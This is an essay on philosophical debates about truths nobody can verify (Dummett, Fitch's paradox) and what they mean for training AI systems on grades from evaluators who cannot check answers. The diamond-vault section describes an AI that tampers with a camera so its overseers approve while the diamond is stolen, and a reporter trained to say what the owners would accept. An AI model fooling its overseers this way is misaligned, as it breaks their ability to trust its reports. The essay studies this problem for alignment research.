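# Verification-transcendent truth and uncheckable facts as training targets for AI

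## Questions whose answers exist but cannot be checked

A verification-transcendent truth is one that nobody, or nobody in some stated group, could ever establish. The phrase comes from a philosophical dispute over whether it makes sense to call a statement true when no possible evidence would settle it. People who train AI systems now face a practical version of this dispute, because they improve a model by grading its answers. When graders cannot determine the correct answer to a question, it is unclear what the model learns from their grades, and some philosophers would doubt that the question has a true answer at all.

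### True, verified and verifiable

In ordinary talk, people don't clearly distinguish between true, verified and verifiable statements. A statement is true if things are as it describes them, verified if somebody has established that they are, and verifiable if somebody could. "There are fourteen spoons in the drawer" may be true and is verifiable before anyone opens the drawer, but it is verified only once someone counts them. The word "verifiable" causes most of the trouble because its meaning depends on who is checking and what counts as possible for them.

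Whether an answer can be checked also depends on how much evidence counts as establishing it. Ayer (1952), in *Ayer's Verificationism*, an extract from the book *Language, Truth, and Logic*, distinguished strong verification, in which experience settles a statement conclusively, from weak verification, in which experience makes it probable. He rejected the strong sense as a test of whether a statement means anything, because general laws ("arsenic is poisonous") and statements about the remote past would all fail it. The weaker standard also suits grading. An evaluator, meaning the person, group or program that grades an AI's answers during training, only needs its verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" to be right nearly all the time. An answer is uncheckable for an evaluator that cannot judge it that reliably.

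Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false. It leaves open whether anyone can find out which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives the example of the number of dinosaurs that ever lived. There was some definite number of them, and every whole number is odd or even. So either "the number was odd" or "the number was even" is true, but almost certainly nobody will ever learn which. Semantic realists accept this reasoning and hold that a statement can be true even if it is impossible to verify. Semantic anti-realists, of whom the British philosopher Michael Dummett was the most influential, deny this.

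A question is determinate if it has a correct answer, whether or not anyone can find it. On the realist's view, "Was the number of dinosaurs odd?" is determinate, even though we have no hope of finding the answer.

### Out of reach for whom

Some answers can be checked by one person but not by another. A reader who knows no Hungarian cannot tell whether a Hungarian contract has been translated correctly, but a lawyer in Budapest could check it in an afternoon. In the AI literature, a latent variable is a feature of the world that a given party cannot observe directly but may be able to infer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) uses Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed, and roughly where it was, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet remained latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Galle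 pointed a telescope at the predicted spot and found it about one degree away. Their inference was good enough to grade an answer by even before he saw it, so a latent fact can still be checkable.

Other answers cannot be checked by anyone in practice. A jailer standing by Socrates's bed the night before he took the hemlock could have heard whether he sneezed in his sleep, but no record exists, and no instrument could now recover the sound. Ayer's example of something unverifiable in practice was the existence of mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could yet take anyone there to look, but Ayer knew what observation would decide the question. The Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed the far side in 1959. Practical limits can therefore change, although it is hard to imagine what would let anyone check whether Socrates sneezed.

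There are also truths that nobody could know even in principle, some of them about ordinary things. Suppose a family keeps coins in a jar, spends them a few at a time, and never counts them. If the jar once held an even number, then it is true that "the jar held an even number of coins, and nobody ever knows that it did." To know the whole statement, a person would have to know its first half. That knowledge would make the second half false, and nobody can know a falsehood. (If the number was odd, the matching statement about oddness is true instead.) Even a perfect recording of the jar wouldn't help, because revealing the number would make the statement false. Someone could easily have counted the coins, but nobody could know both that the number was even and that nobody ever knows this. The logician Frederic Fitch published the general argument in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of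 Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) gives the full proof.

A question with no answer can look just like one whose answer exists but cannot be checked. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that has built a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Inspecting every atom on the plate would not settle whether it is really a strawberry, because it is undecided which patterns of atoms count as strawberries. They conclude that a model does not have to get such a question right. Nobody can tell the answer to the question about the sneeze either, but the difference matters a good deal for training because, on the realist's view, an AI that answers that question can be wrong.

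### What a grade can depend on

A language model computes its answers with a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training by feedback scores the model's answers and changes these numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program can compute the scores if there is a list of correct answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into two steps.

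In the first step people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to assign each answer a number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If two answers have equal rewards, people are predicted to choose each with even odds, and if A's reward is higher by 2, A has about an 88% chance of being chosen. The reward model is trained so that its rewards best reproduce the choices people made. The second step trains the original model to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable.

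That formula has no term for truth. The rewards will favour whatever people reliably prefer, whether that is the true answer or a fluent falsehood, and the calculation is the same either way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data as a "proxy signal", a stand-in for wishes that nobody can write down as a precise objective.

The training target is what the answers are meant to match, such as the truth or the evaluator's verdict. The training signal is the score computed in training, which can depend only on what the evaluator has access to.

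Friedl and colleagues give an example in which developers train a model to answer questions about the weather from reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed. When the question is about temperature, the answer scores 1 if it equals the measurement and 0 otherwise. When the question is whether the sun was shining, the developers still want a true answer, so the target is just as clear. But they have no measurement of sunshine, so the score cannot depend on it directly.

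Developers without sunshine records could still grade answers about sunshine indirectly. Sunshine affects temperature, so they could guess from thermometer readings whether a day was sunny and grade by that guess. The guess would be right on most days but wrong on warm, overcast ones. A training signal can therefore track facts that nobody can check, with varying accuracy. People usually need to know how accurate the signal is, but they can't measure that without the missing data.

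The reason data are missing makes no difference to the score. The formula includes neither the reading on a hidden thermometer nor the events of a night in Athens in 399 BC. These cases look very different philosophically but nearly the same as engineering problems, which is a large part of why people talk past each other on this subject.

### The diamond in the vault

The best-known illustration of the gap comes from the report by Christiano and colleagues, in which an AI runs a security vault that protects a diamond. The vault's sensors and machinery are too complicated for its owners to operate, and they watch the diamond through a camera.

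The system is built around a prediction model, which takes in the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and outputs what the camera would show next. People watch predicted videos and judge how good the outcome looks, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches many possible action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video they would judge to be good.

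Some sequences win human approval by stopping the thief. In others, the diamond is gone, but the camera no longer works correctly and the video still shows a diamond on its pedestal. People judge both videos the same way, so the search does not favor the sequence that keeps the diamond safe.

Yet the prediction model seems to have the information its owners lack. It correctly predicted that the camera would show a diamond after a long and peculiar series of actions, and it is hard to see how it could do this without somehow representing the tampering. Christiano and colleagues reasonably put "knows" in quotation marks when they say that the model knows. Their analysis assumes a model that reasons with an explicit network of causes and effects, in which the tampering must appear somewhere, but they grant that a real model would be messier and might rely on shortcuts. A model that had only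 learned that certain actions tend to be followed by pleasant footage would contain much less information about the tampering. The example requires a model that represents the tampering itself, which is plausible for a system able to plan elaborate interference with a camera.

Christiano and colleagues think it is worth adding more cameras to watch the diamond and one another, but they do not want safety to depend on extra sensors, since a capable enough search might find a plan that defeats those too. They therefore propose adding a component to the prediction model, which they call a reporter, that uses the model's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

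The reporter also has to be trained, and its training signal can again differ from the truth. The owners can grade its answers when the action sequence is simple enough to follow, but in the cases they care about, they would often mark "yes" as correct when the diamond was gone. They can train on the easy cases and hope that honest answers carry over to the hard ones, but a reporter that has learned to give whatever answer the owners would accept scores just as well on the easy cases.

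The diamond is either on the pedestal or not, and a person who could walk into the vault and test the stone would know which. The fact is inaccessible only to particular people with a particular camera, but that is enough to prevent the score from depending on it.

### Graders who know less than the model

The vault was a thought experiment about future systems in 2021, but by 2026 evaluators were encountering a milder version of the problem in ordinary testing. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with a known answer, and gave them to several AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49. Its score looked lower at first, but when the team asked the specialists about several answers that had been marked wrong, the mistakes turned out to be in the specialists' own solutions.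 The corrected solutions all agreed with the model's answers.

A larger audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Physicists re-examined answers that six standard tests had scored as errors. In the three tests that draw on public exercises and examinations, they blamed the model in only 4 of 152 cases. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference solutions or bad grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for the tension in a rope because the model had written P/(3√6) instead of the equivalent √6P/18. Training on scores from those keys would have pushed the model away from correct physics.

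For these three tests, however, Ansari and colleagues audited only questions on which every attempt by one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had been marked wrong. Their count therefore measures how often graders reject a correct answer, but not how often they accept an incorrect one. In the vault example, accepting an incorrect answer is the mistake that would cause the owners to lose the diamond.

Physics answers are also easier to check, since a specialist who doubts the answer key can redo the calculation. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider work that can't be checked this way. Their main example is using a large body of indirect, overlapping evidence to decide whether a new AI system is safe. They argue that human judgment on such tasks is systematically flawed, so approval does not indicate correctness,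 and that training on approval makes the problem worse because it removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. They support this argument with examples but do not measure how common the remaining mistakes are, which would be hard to do because human reviewers miss them.

A model can learn more than its graders from the same data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. The operator cannot interpret the cloud of laser points, but the drone's AI may be able to use it to work out the shape and distance of everything nearby. Giving the operator more of the same data would not help them interpret it.

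Two separate questions remain. The first is whether an uncheckable truth is a coherent training target, or whether "the true answer" means nothing if it can differ from every verdict anyone could reach. Few people would doubt that there is a true answer about the diamond, but philosophers have argued for decades over cases like Socrates's sneeze. The second is whether training can reach such a target, given that every training signal has to be built from what some evaluator can check.

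## Dummett's arguments that truth cannot outrun verification

Michael Dummett asked what it is to understand a sentence such as "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock". He argued that nothing in how people learn or use the sentence could tie it to a fact that nobody can detect. If he was right, a developer who wants a model to report the truth about the sneeze, beyond what any evidence could support, has not yet described a training target.

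The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains that Dummett proposed separate debates about realism for different subjects, so a person might be an anti-realist about arithmetic and a realist about the past. His arguments are therefore templates to try out on one kind of statement at a time. They concern a sentence's truth condition, which is how things have to be for the sentence to be true.

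### Learning from what people can recognize

A child learns "it's raining" from people who say it when rain is falling, and who correct the child for saying it in sunshine. Dummett's acquisition argument starts from cases like this:

1. We learn what a sentence means from other people's use of it, in circumstances that they and we can recognize.
2. This training teaches us which recognizable circumstances justify accepting the sentence and which justify rejecting it.
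3. If a truth condition can hold without anyone being able to recognize it, nobody can point it out to a learner or correct a learner who misses it.
4. So nobody could have learned to connect a sentence with a truth condition of that kind.
5. We have learned the sentences in question, and we understand them.

Conclusion: what we understand by these sentences is not a truth condition that can hold unrecognizably.

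McGlynn (2006) treats the acquisition argument as a challenge to the realist to explain how we acquired a certain concept that the realist credits us with. That seems the fairest reading, because people may learn some things less directly, so "nobody could have learned it" may not follow from "nobody can point it out". Slade (1982), in *Anti-Realism*, a thesis defending Dummett, denies that acquisition offers an independent route to Dummett's conclusion and relies on Dummett's other argument instead.

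### Showing what one understands

The manifestation argument depends on Dummett's view that the meaning of a statement is "exhaustively determined by its use" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He compared meaning to the powers of a chess piece, which consist entirely in its role in the game. If two players move the bishop in the same way in every position, it makes no sense to suppose that one of them privately has a different piece in mind. Dummett's reason was that we use language to communicate, and any part of the meaning hidden in one speaker's mind could never reach another.

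The philosopher Alexander Miller sets out the argument in twelve steps in the entry on realism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a shorter form it runs:

1. We understand the sentences of some subject.
2. Suppose that their truth conditions can hold although nobody could recognize that they do.
3. To understand a sentence is to know its truth condition.
4. Understanding a sentence consists in practical abilities, which speakers show when they use it.
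5. No practical ability shows knowledge of a truth condition that can hold unrecognizably.
6. So we do not understand these sentences, which contradicts the starting point.

Conclusion: the supposition was wrong, and the truth conditions of these sentences cannot hold unrecognizably.

Miller illustrates the link between understanding and ability with an example from Crispin Wright, a British philosopher who developed Dummett's arguments. Someone shows that she understands "this is bitter" by tasting the food and telling whether it is bitter. Nobody can do anything similar for Goldbach's conjecture, the statement that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A person who understands the conjecture can still weigh evidence for it, notice when nothing she knows bears on it, draw consequences from it, and tell when to say that somebody else believes it. Wright argues that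 we can describe all these abilities without mentioning a truth condition that lies beyond evidence.

The contradiction shows only that at least one of the premises must be rejected. Somebody could keep the unrecognizable truth conditions and deny that understanding a sentence means knowing its truth condition. Wright (1979), in *Strawson on Anti-Realism*, lists this among the positions open to an anti-realist. On this view, the sentences have truth conditions, but these have nothing to do with what the sentences mean to us. Someone who holds it still accepts truths that outrun verification and denies only that we have them in mind when we speak.

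### Justified assertion in place of truth

Dummett himself proposed explaining a sentence's meaning through the circumstances that justify asserting it. For example, cosmologists say that the entropy of the Big Bang was remarkably low because they agree that certain observations and calculations justify saying so. On Dummett's account, someone who knows what would justify the statement knows what it means. He modeled this on intuitionism, a school of mathematics that regards numbers as mental constructions and accepts only a proof as justification for a mathematical statement.

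Goldbach's conjecture shows why this account puts bivalence in doubt. Dummett accepted that "28 is the sum of two primes" is either true or false, since anyone can go through the finitely many pairs of smaller numbers that add up to 28 and either find two primes, such as 5 and 23, or establish that there are none. The conjecture, however, makes the same claim about every even number greater than 2, and there are infinitely many of them. Checking them one by one would refute the conjecture if it turned up a counterexample, but if there is none, the search never ends. When Dummett was writing, nobody had a proof or a counterexample, or knew a method guaranteed to produce one or the other.

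A realist replies that either every even number passes the test or some number fails it, so the conjecture was true or false all along. Dummett thought this reply treats the infinite series as if someone had surveyed it. Wright (2000) summarizes the reasoning in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*. If a statement can be true only if somebody could know it, then we can be sure that either it or its negation is true only if we can be sure that somebody could know one of them. Nobody had that assurance about the conjecture, so Dummett declined to assert that it was true or false. A proof or a counterexample would remove his reason for declining.

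Dummett's anti-realism is milder than the verificationism of Ayer and the logical positivists, who called some unverifiable statements meaningless. Slade points out that Dummett's anti-realist finds a sentence meaningful even if no method is sure to settle it. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is meaningful on this view because we know what a proof of it would have to do.

It also falls short of admitting that some truths are unverifiable, as Crispin Wright argues in *Dummett and Revisionism*. An intuitionist can admit that we have no guarantee of a proof or a refutation of the conjecture, and still deny that there could be a mathematical statement that nothing would settle. In intuitionist mathematics, proving "not P" means proving that nobody could ever prove P. If someone showed that the conjecture has neither a proof nor a refutation, they would have refuted it by showing that it has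 no proof, which contradicts their showing that it has no refutation. So even somebody who accepts bivalence for undecided statements has not thereby accepted that truth may outrun verification, only that we have no guarantee that it doesn't.

The reasoning works less well outside mathematics. Dummett imagined a man named Jones, now dead, who never faced danger, so that no evidence could ever show whether he was brave. Under the mathematical rule for "not", we may assert "Jones was not brave" as soon as we know that no investigation could justify calling him brave. But then we would be saying he lacked courage only because he had led a quiet life. Wright concluded that nobody had yet found the right account of negation for everyday statements. Slade thought the difficulties could not be overcome, and proposed that the conditions that verify a sentence and those that falsify it should together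 determine its meaning.

Wright also doubted that anti-realists must give up as much ordinary logic as Dummett supposed. A novelist can make a character either a widower or a bachelor and never decide which. In the fiction, "he is a widower or a bachelor" is true, although neither half is. If truth sometimes works like that, a person can still assert "P or not P" without supposing that one of the two is true without our knowing it.

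### Familiar words in sentences nobody can check

The simplest reply to Dummett is that we learn expressions and how to combine them, rather than learning each sentence separately. We learn "sneezed" from people sneezing, "in his sleep" from sleepers and "the night before" from calendars and conversation. We can then understand "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock" without anyone showing us the sneeze. Philosophers call this feature of language compositionality. If the reply works, the acquisition argument fails because we could have learned what the sentence means even though nobody can point out the sneeze.

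An anti-realist can agree that we understand the sentence by way of its words, but disagrees with the realist about what we understand when we put them together. Perhaps understanding "sneezed" is only knowing what sneezes look and sound like and what traces they leave. Understanding the whole sentence would then be only knowing what would count as evidence about Socrates. Realists point to our readiness to say "he either sneezed or he didn't, whatever anyone believes". Anti-realists answer that we say this because we have mistakenly carried the notion of truth over from cases where it applies to cases where it doesn't. If so, the mistake is very widespread, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably asks how modern science could be so successful with it built in.

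We can also give a plausible account of how we might have learned to think like realists. Before a coin lands, we say that it will come up heads or tails, and we say that one ticket in a lottery of a million will win. In both cases we assert an "or" statement before we can assert any of its parts. It is a short step to saying that the number of dinosaurs was odd or even, where we will never be able to assert either part, and then to thinking that one of the parts must be true. The anti-realist can object to the last step because the coin lands and somebody draws the ticket, whereas nobody will ever count the dinosaurs. That may be a fair objection to whether we are entitled to the step, but the acquisition argument needed the stronger claim that we could not have learned to take it.

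Developmental psychology bears on the premise that all meaning comes from other people's use of words. Four-month-old infants, who have no words yet, look at the area around a hidden object in ways that suggest they represent it as still existing behind the screen. This is good evidence that some concepts come before language. It is weaker evidence for a concept of undetectable truth, because anyone can move the screen and look.

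The compositionality reply has been less successful against the manifestation argument. In *Compositionality and the Manifestation Challenge*, Byrne (2005) reviewed earlier attempts to use it to defend realism and judged that they failed. Even if our understanding of familiar words could let us grasp a truth condition that we couldn't recognize as holding, Dummett would still ask what we do that shows we grasp it.

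### Statements about the past

For sentences about the past, the realist can appeal to a more specific kind of rule, called a truth-value link, that connects the tenses. If "it is raining here" is true when said on a Tuesday, then "it rained there on that Tuesday" is true when said a century later, even if every record of the weather has vanished. We can learn "it is raining" from rain that we see, and we can then use the link to understand what it takes for the past-tense sentence to be true, without having to observe the past.

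An anti-realist can accept the link but deny that it helps. To apply it a century later, a speaker has to know whether "it is raining" was true on that Tuesday. That is also a question about the past, which the speaker can answer only from surviving evidence. The link ensures that the two statements have the same truth value, but it does not settle what understanding either one involves beyond knowing what would support it.

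The British philosopher Peter Strawson raised a related objection. Lord Anglesey's valet could say "Lord Anglesey had his leg shot off at Wellington's side" from what he had seen that afternoon, while we have to rely on historians. If meaning depends on what justifies an assertion, Strawson argued, the valet and we mean different things by the same words. Wright replied that realists already accept something similar. What must have happened for "Strawson once visited Warwick" to be true depends on when someone says it, but nobody concludes that the sentence is ambiguous. An anti-realist can likewise say that understanding the past tense means understanding how the grounds for an assertion change over time.

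John McDowell tried to meet the demand for manifestation. He argued that speakers can show that they grasp a truth condition if they can sometimes detect a state of affairs of that kind, even if they can't detect it on every occasion. Somebody who saw the rain on Tuesday and remembers it on Wednesday is responding to a past fact, and her use of "it rained" shows that she knows what such a fact is. She understands the words in the same way when they are about rain that nobody remembers. Strawson added that when evidence is bound to be missing, we can also respond suitably by saying that we shall never know.

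On the realist's view, a speaker can grasp truth conditions that may hold undetectably. Wright asked what such a speaker could ever do to set herself apart from one who has learned only what justifies and what undermines each assertion. Both say "it rained" when they remember rain, consult the records when they don't, and say "we shall never know" about Socrates. Wright found no answer in Strawson. His question is hard, but the reverse question is just as hard, since nothing the second speaker does shows that he grasps *only* the conditions of justified assertion.

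Wright later made a concession that helps McDowell. In a long note to his 2000 paper, he suggests that we may have to understand the tenses together, just as nobody could properly grasp the even numerals without the odd ones. He adds that people keep abilities that circumstances stop them from using, as a swimmer crossing a desert keeps the ability to swim. If our ability to recognize present sneezes counts towards our grasp of past ones, more of our behaviour manifests that grasp than Dummett allowed.

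### Redundant or impossible

Dummett's argument, as Miller reconstructs it, depends most on the premise that no practical ability ever shows knowledge of an unrecognizable truth condition. Wright's survey of what speakers can do with Goldbach's conjecture supports only the weaker claim that we can describe their abilities without crediting them with such knowledge. That would make the realist's description of those abilities unnecessary, but it could still be accurate.

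Miller's *What is the manifestation argument?* (2002) separated a strong version of the challenge from a weak one. He argued that anti-realists in effect concede that realism can meet the strong version. He also argued that nobody has given a good reason to impose the weak version, and that realism can meet it as well. His defence draws on Strawson and on McDowell, who had appealed to the platitude that to assert something is to put it forward as true. If so, people who know what they are asserting when they say "Socrates sneezed" know what would make it true, and they show this whenever they use the sentence competently. Gamble's *Manifestability and semantic realism* (2003) criticized Miller for trying to defend realism while accepting Dummett's starting point, the idea that understanding must be observable in how people use language.

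Some realists reject that starting point. Linguists and philosophers who follow Noam Chomsky think much of our knowledge of language is unconscious, and see no reason why all of it should show in what we say. The psychologist Wim De Neys found some support for the general idea in studies of reasoning. Many university students deny that "boats have wheels" follows from "all vehicles have wheels" and "boats are vehicles", although it does. But their skin conductance rises, they take longer to answer, and they feel less confident than they do with an ordinary syllogism, as if they had registered the rule that their answer breaks. This suggests that people grasp more than their answers reveal, but it does not affect Dummett's main claim, because anyone can check whether a syllogism is valid, and the students' hesitation is itself observable.

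### Lizzie Borden

In 1893 a Massachusetts jury acquitted Lizzie Borden of killing her father and stepmother, and people have argued about the case ever since. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used it as an example in lectures published in 1994, after giving up his earlier view that truth is what inquirers would be justified in believing under good enough conditions. We may never be able to establish that Borden killed them with an axe, but if she did, that is what makes the claim true. Putnam asked, "did we ever think that all killers can be recognized as such?" He saw nothing mysterious in some truths escaping recognition, because in this case it means only that some killings do.

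Putnam's example appeals to common sense, but Wright argued that an anti-realist need not resist it. Suppose that a statement can be true only if there are describable conditions under which a person would judge it correctly. The Borden killings meet this requirement, because a witness in the house would have been in such conditions, as would Lizzie herself. We don't need to be able to reach the same position from our own place and time. Wright compares this to being told that someone is standing behind you. You check by turning round, and although the person is then no longer behind you, you have still checked what you were told.

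That answer lets the anti-realist accept ordinary lost facts about the past, such as Socrates's sneeze, since a jailer at the bedside would have heard it. But Dummett's arguments were supposed to cast doubt on just such facts, and Wright grants that he may seem to be undermining the whole worry about the past tense. A stricter anti-realist can insist that only evidence available to us now counts, but must then tell Putnam that it may be wrong to assume that Borden either did it or did not, a view few people will find easier to believe than realism.

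Putnam's second example was "there are no intelligent extraterrestrials", which he thought might be true even though nobody could verify it, even in principle. Wright replied that someone could justifiably hold a view on the question without searching, given a good enough theory of how intelligent life arises and enough data on how matter is distributed through the universe. If Putnam meant that even a perfect theory might give the wrong answer through bad luck, then he and the anti-realist do disagree. [Fitch's proof](#) raises a different kind of case, in which checking a truth would make it false.

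### Trouble for assertion conditions

By 2012 Wright thought that Dummett's side had lost the debate over his replacement for truth conditions, and that the debate was over. In *Meaning and Assertibility*, Wright (2012) explains why he had abandoned that replacement by the early 1980s. Whatever justifies asserting "it will rain tomorrow" also justifies asserting "all the evidence is that it will rain tomorrow", and vice versa, so on Dummett's account the two sentences ought to mean the same. They plainly don't, as putting each into a conditional shows. "If it will rain tomorrow, it is rational to pack your waterproofs" is a doubtful claim, because you may have no inkling of the rain. The advice is sound if the condition is instead "if all the evidence is that it will rain tomorrow".

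The reverse problem is that a sentence with one meaning can be justified in many ways. You may be justified in saying that it rained last night because you heard it, the streets are wet, the air smells fresh, or you remember getting soaked. Whether each of these supports the claim depends on your other beliefs (wet streets are weak evidence if street cleaners have just been by). No one has found a way to derive such an open-ended list from the meanings of individual words. Wright thought it more natural to suppose that we first understand the sentence and can then work out what would support it.

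He also doubted the idea of a justified assertion. Evidence alone never justifies saying something, because whether to say it also depends on what the speaker wants. The same evidence might justify an honest report, a lie or a joke. Philosophers who call an assertion justified implicitly assume that the speaker is trying to say what is true, so they need some notion of truth before they can explain justification.

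Slade, who defends Dummett, raises a difficulty about new instruments. If the available ways of checking a sentence fix its meaning, a sufficiently radical new way of checking must change that meaning. Photography of the far side of the moon, first done by the Soviets, might be such a method, but the photographs are more naturally described as answering an old question than as replacing it with a new one. Slade accepts that the meaning changes in such cases, and also accepts the kind of relativism that follows, which Dummett did not want.

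None of this shows that realism is right. As Wright observed in 1979, one can doubt that we grasp undetectable truth conditions without having a better account to offer, and perhaps no single notion explains the meaning of every sentence. The realist must still answer Dummett's question, even though Dummett's own replacement fails. That failure does remove one reason to think an anti-realist answer must be available.

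### An analogy with training

Dummett's language learner resembles a model whose developers grade it only on cases they can check, though Dummett did not make this comparison himself. On the vault's easy cases, a reporter that tracks where the diamond is gets the same scores as one that predicts what the owners would conclude. Similarly, nothing a child hears distinguishes "true" from "justified by the evidence people go by".

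Part of Dummett's reasoning therefore carries over, because a finite training set does not fix the concept that a learner takes from it. This is true of checkable subjects too, since any finite list of examples fits more than one rule. But the scores support "what the owners would conclude" no more than "where the diamond is". Dummett favoured the checkable concept because he thought that use exhausts meaning. We need not think this about a model, because its answers in new cases depend on its internal computations and on everything else it has learned. A model that has learned "diamond" and "pedestal" from thousands of other tasks may combine them here in the way that the compositionality reply describes, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

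Dummett's arguments concern conditions that nobody can recognize, teacher or pupil, but a model may have evidence that its evaluator lacks. The AI of the laser-scanning drone can recognize the shape of a nearby wall even though its operator cannot, so Dummett's arguments give no reason to deny that the AI could grasp that condition. Anti-realists should also accept that there is a fact about whether the diamond is in the vault, since somebody could walk in and look. The arguments count against a training target only when the model cannot get the evidence either. If a model says that Socrates sneezed, realists and anti-realists can agree that it has no grounds for the claim, and they will disagree only about whether the claim might still be true.

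## The proof that some truths cannot be known

Anti-realists of Dummett's kind held that every truth is knowable. In *Tennant's troubles*, Timothy Williamson recalls that the anti-realism discussed at Oxford when he studied there, from 1973 to 1980, included this principle but not the far stronger claim that every truth is actually known by somebody. Its defenders did not mention a short proof, in print since 1963, that the weaker claim implies the stronger one. The proof applies to any truth that nobody ever knows, such as the number of coins in the family's jar.

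### The proof line by line

In the notation, p and q stand for any statements, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". K means "somebody knows at some time that", ◇ means "it is possible that", and □ means "it is necessary that". ∀p means "for every statement p", and ∃p means "for some statement p". The proof starts from two claims:

- The knowability principle: ∀p(p → ◇Kp). If a statement is true, somebody could know it.
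- Ignorance: ∃p(p ∧ ¬Kp). Some statement is true although nobody ever knows it.

It also uses four rules:

- Distribution: whoever knows "p and q" knows p and knows q.
- Factivity: if somebody knows p, then p is true.
- Necessitation: anything provable without assumptions is necessary.
- If ¬p is necessary, then p is not possible.

Let p be "the jar held an even number of coins", and suppose that this is true and that nobody ever knows it.

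1. p ∧ ¬Kp. This is the supposition about the jar.
2. (p ∧ ¬Kp) → ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). The knowability principle covers every statement, so it covers the whole of line 1.
3. ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). From lines 1 and 2, somebody could know that the number was even and that nobody ever knows it.
4. K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Suppose, for the sake of argument, that somebody does know this.
5. Kp ∧ K¬Kp. By distribution, somebody knows each half.
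6. Kp ∧ ¬Kp. By factivity, the second half is true, so nobody ever knows p. But somebody does know p.
7. ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Line 4 led to a contradiction, so it is false.
8. □¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Lines 4 to 7 made no use of lines 1 to 3, so line 7 rests on no assumptions and is necessary.
9. ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). It is therefore impossible for anybody to know line 1, which contradicts line 3.

So the knowability principle cannot be true if some truth is unknown. Someone who keeps the principle must say that no truth is unknown, and in ordinary logic it follows that every truth is known by somebody at some time. Some theists believe this because they think God knows every truth. Everyone else has to conclude that if any truth is unknown, some truth is unknowable. The unknowable truth is the whole of line 1 rather than p alone.

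### Church's report and Fitch's paper

The proof comes from the American logician Alonzo Church. In early 1945 he anonymously refereed a paper by Fitch, "A Definition of Value", for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, and his handwritten report contained the argument. According to the list of archive documents in *Fitch, Church and Nagel Papers* (2006), Fitch sent replies, Church wrote a second report, and by mid-April Fitch had withdrawn the paper because of a defect in his definition. When Fitch published the result in 1963, he credited an unnamed referee, whom nobody identified as Church until 2005.

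Fitch apparently saw nothing paradoxical in the proof. He wanted to define what is valuable to a person by what she would desire if she knew some further truth, and unknowable truths cause trouble for such a definition. W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered the proof in 1976 and used it to argue against verificationism. Williamson has since called it an embarrassment to anti-realists rather than a paradox. Others find it paradoxical that a few lines of logic should erase the difference between what people could know and what they do know.

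Church himself doubted the distribution rule. He wrote that someone might believe "p and q" without believing p, since "it is an empirical fact that there are fools". Williamson added that distraction or sudden death could stop a sensible person from drawing the inference. He then found a version of the proof that does not need the rule. Suppose that p is true, and that nobody ever knows p or any "and" statement that includes it. Then the statement "p, and nobody ever knows an 'and' statement that includes p" is true, but nobody can know it. Anyone who knew it would know an "and" statement that includes p, which would make its second half false, and nobody can know a falsehood.

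Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024), in *Unknowable Truths*, are not persuaded by this version either. They argue that if statements true in exactly the same possible circumstances express the same proposition, then a person who knows a certain very strong truth already knows its conjunction with every other truth. They still reject the knowability principle, but on the basis of new arguments, so doubts about distribution are a weak defence of it.

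### Changing the logic

Dummett had already given anti-realists reasons to prefer intuitionistic logic, and Williamson (1982), who was not an anti-realist, showed in *Intuitionism disproved?* that the proof does less damage to their position in that logic. Intuitionists accept the reasoning as far as "there is no truth that nobody ever knows". Getting from there to "every truth is known by somebody" requires cancelling a double negation, which intuitionistic logic does not generally allow. The knowability principle then yields only p → ¬¬Kp: if p is true, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows it.

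An intuitionist can still admit that people are not omniscient by saying "not every truth is known". In intuitionistic logic, this does not imply that some particular truth is unknown. The intuitionist cannot offer an example of a truth that nobody will ever know, but Williamson thought it would be foolish to try.

The coin jar is such an example only if the number of coins was either even or odd. Dummett refused to assume this about things that people could once have checked but no longer can. He pointed out that the realist never produces a particular unknown truth, only a pair of statements, one of which is supposed to be true.

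But p → ¬¬Kp also implies ¬Kp → ¬p, meaning that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. That may be tolerable in mathematics, but it is hard to believe about coins. It also leads to a second contradiction, which Percival pointed out in 1990. Suppose nobody ever knows that the number was even, and nobody ever knows that it wasn't. The first supposition implies that the number was not even, and the second implies that it was not not even. So the intuitionist must deny that there is any statement whose truth or falsity nobody ever learns.

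Williamson's strategy works here too, since the intuitionist can say "not every question gets settled" without naming an unsettled one. This is consistent, but it rules out what a family member looking at the empty jar will want to say, which is that nobody will ever know whether *this* number was even.

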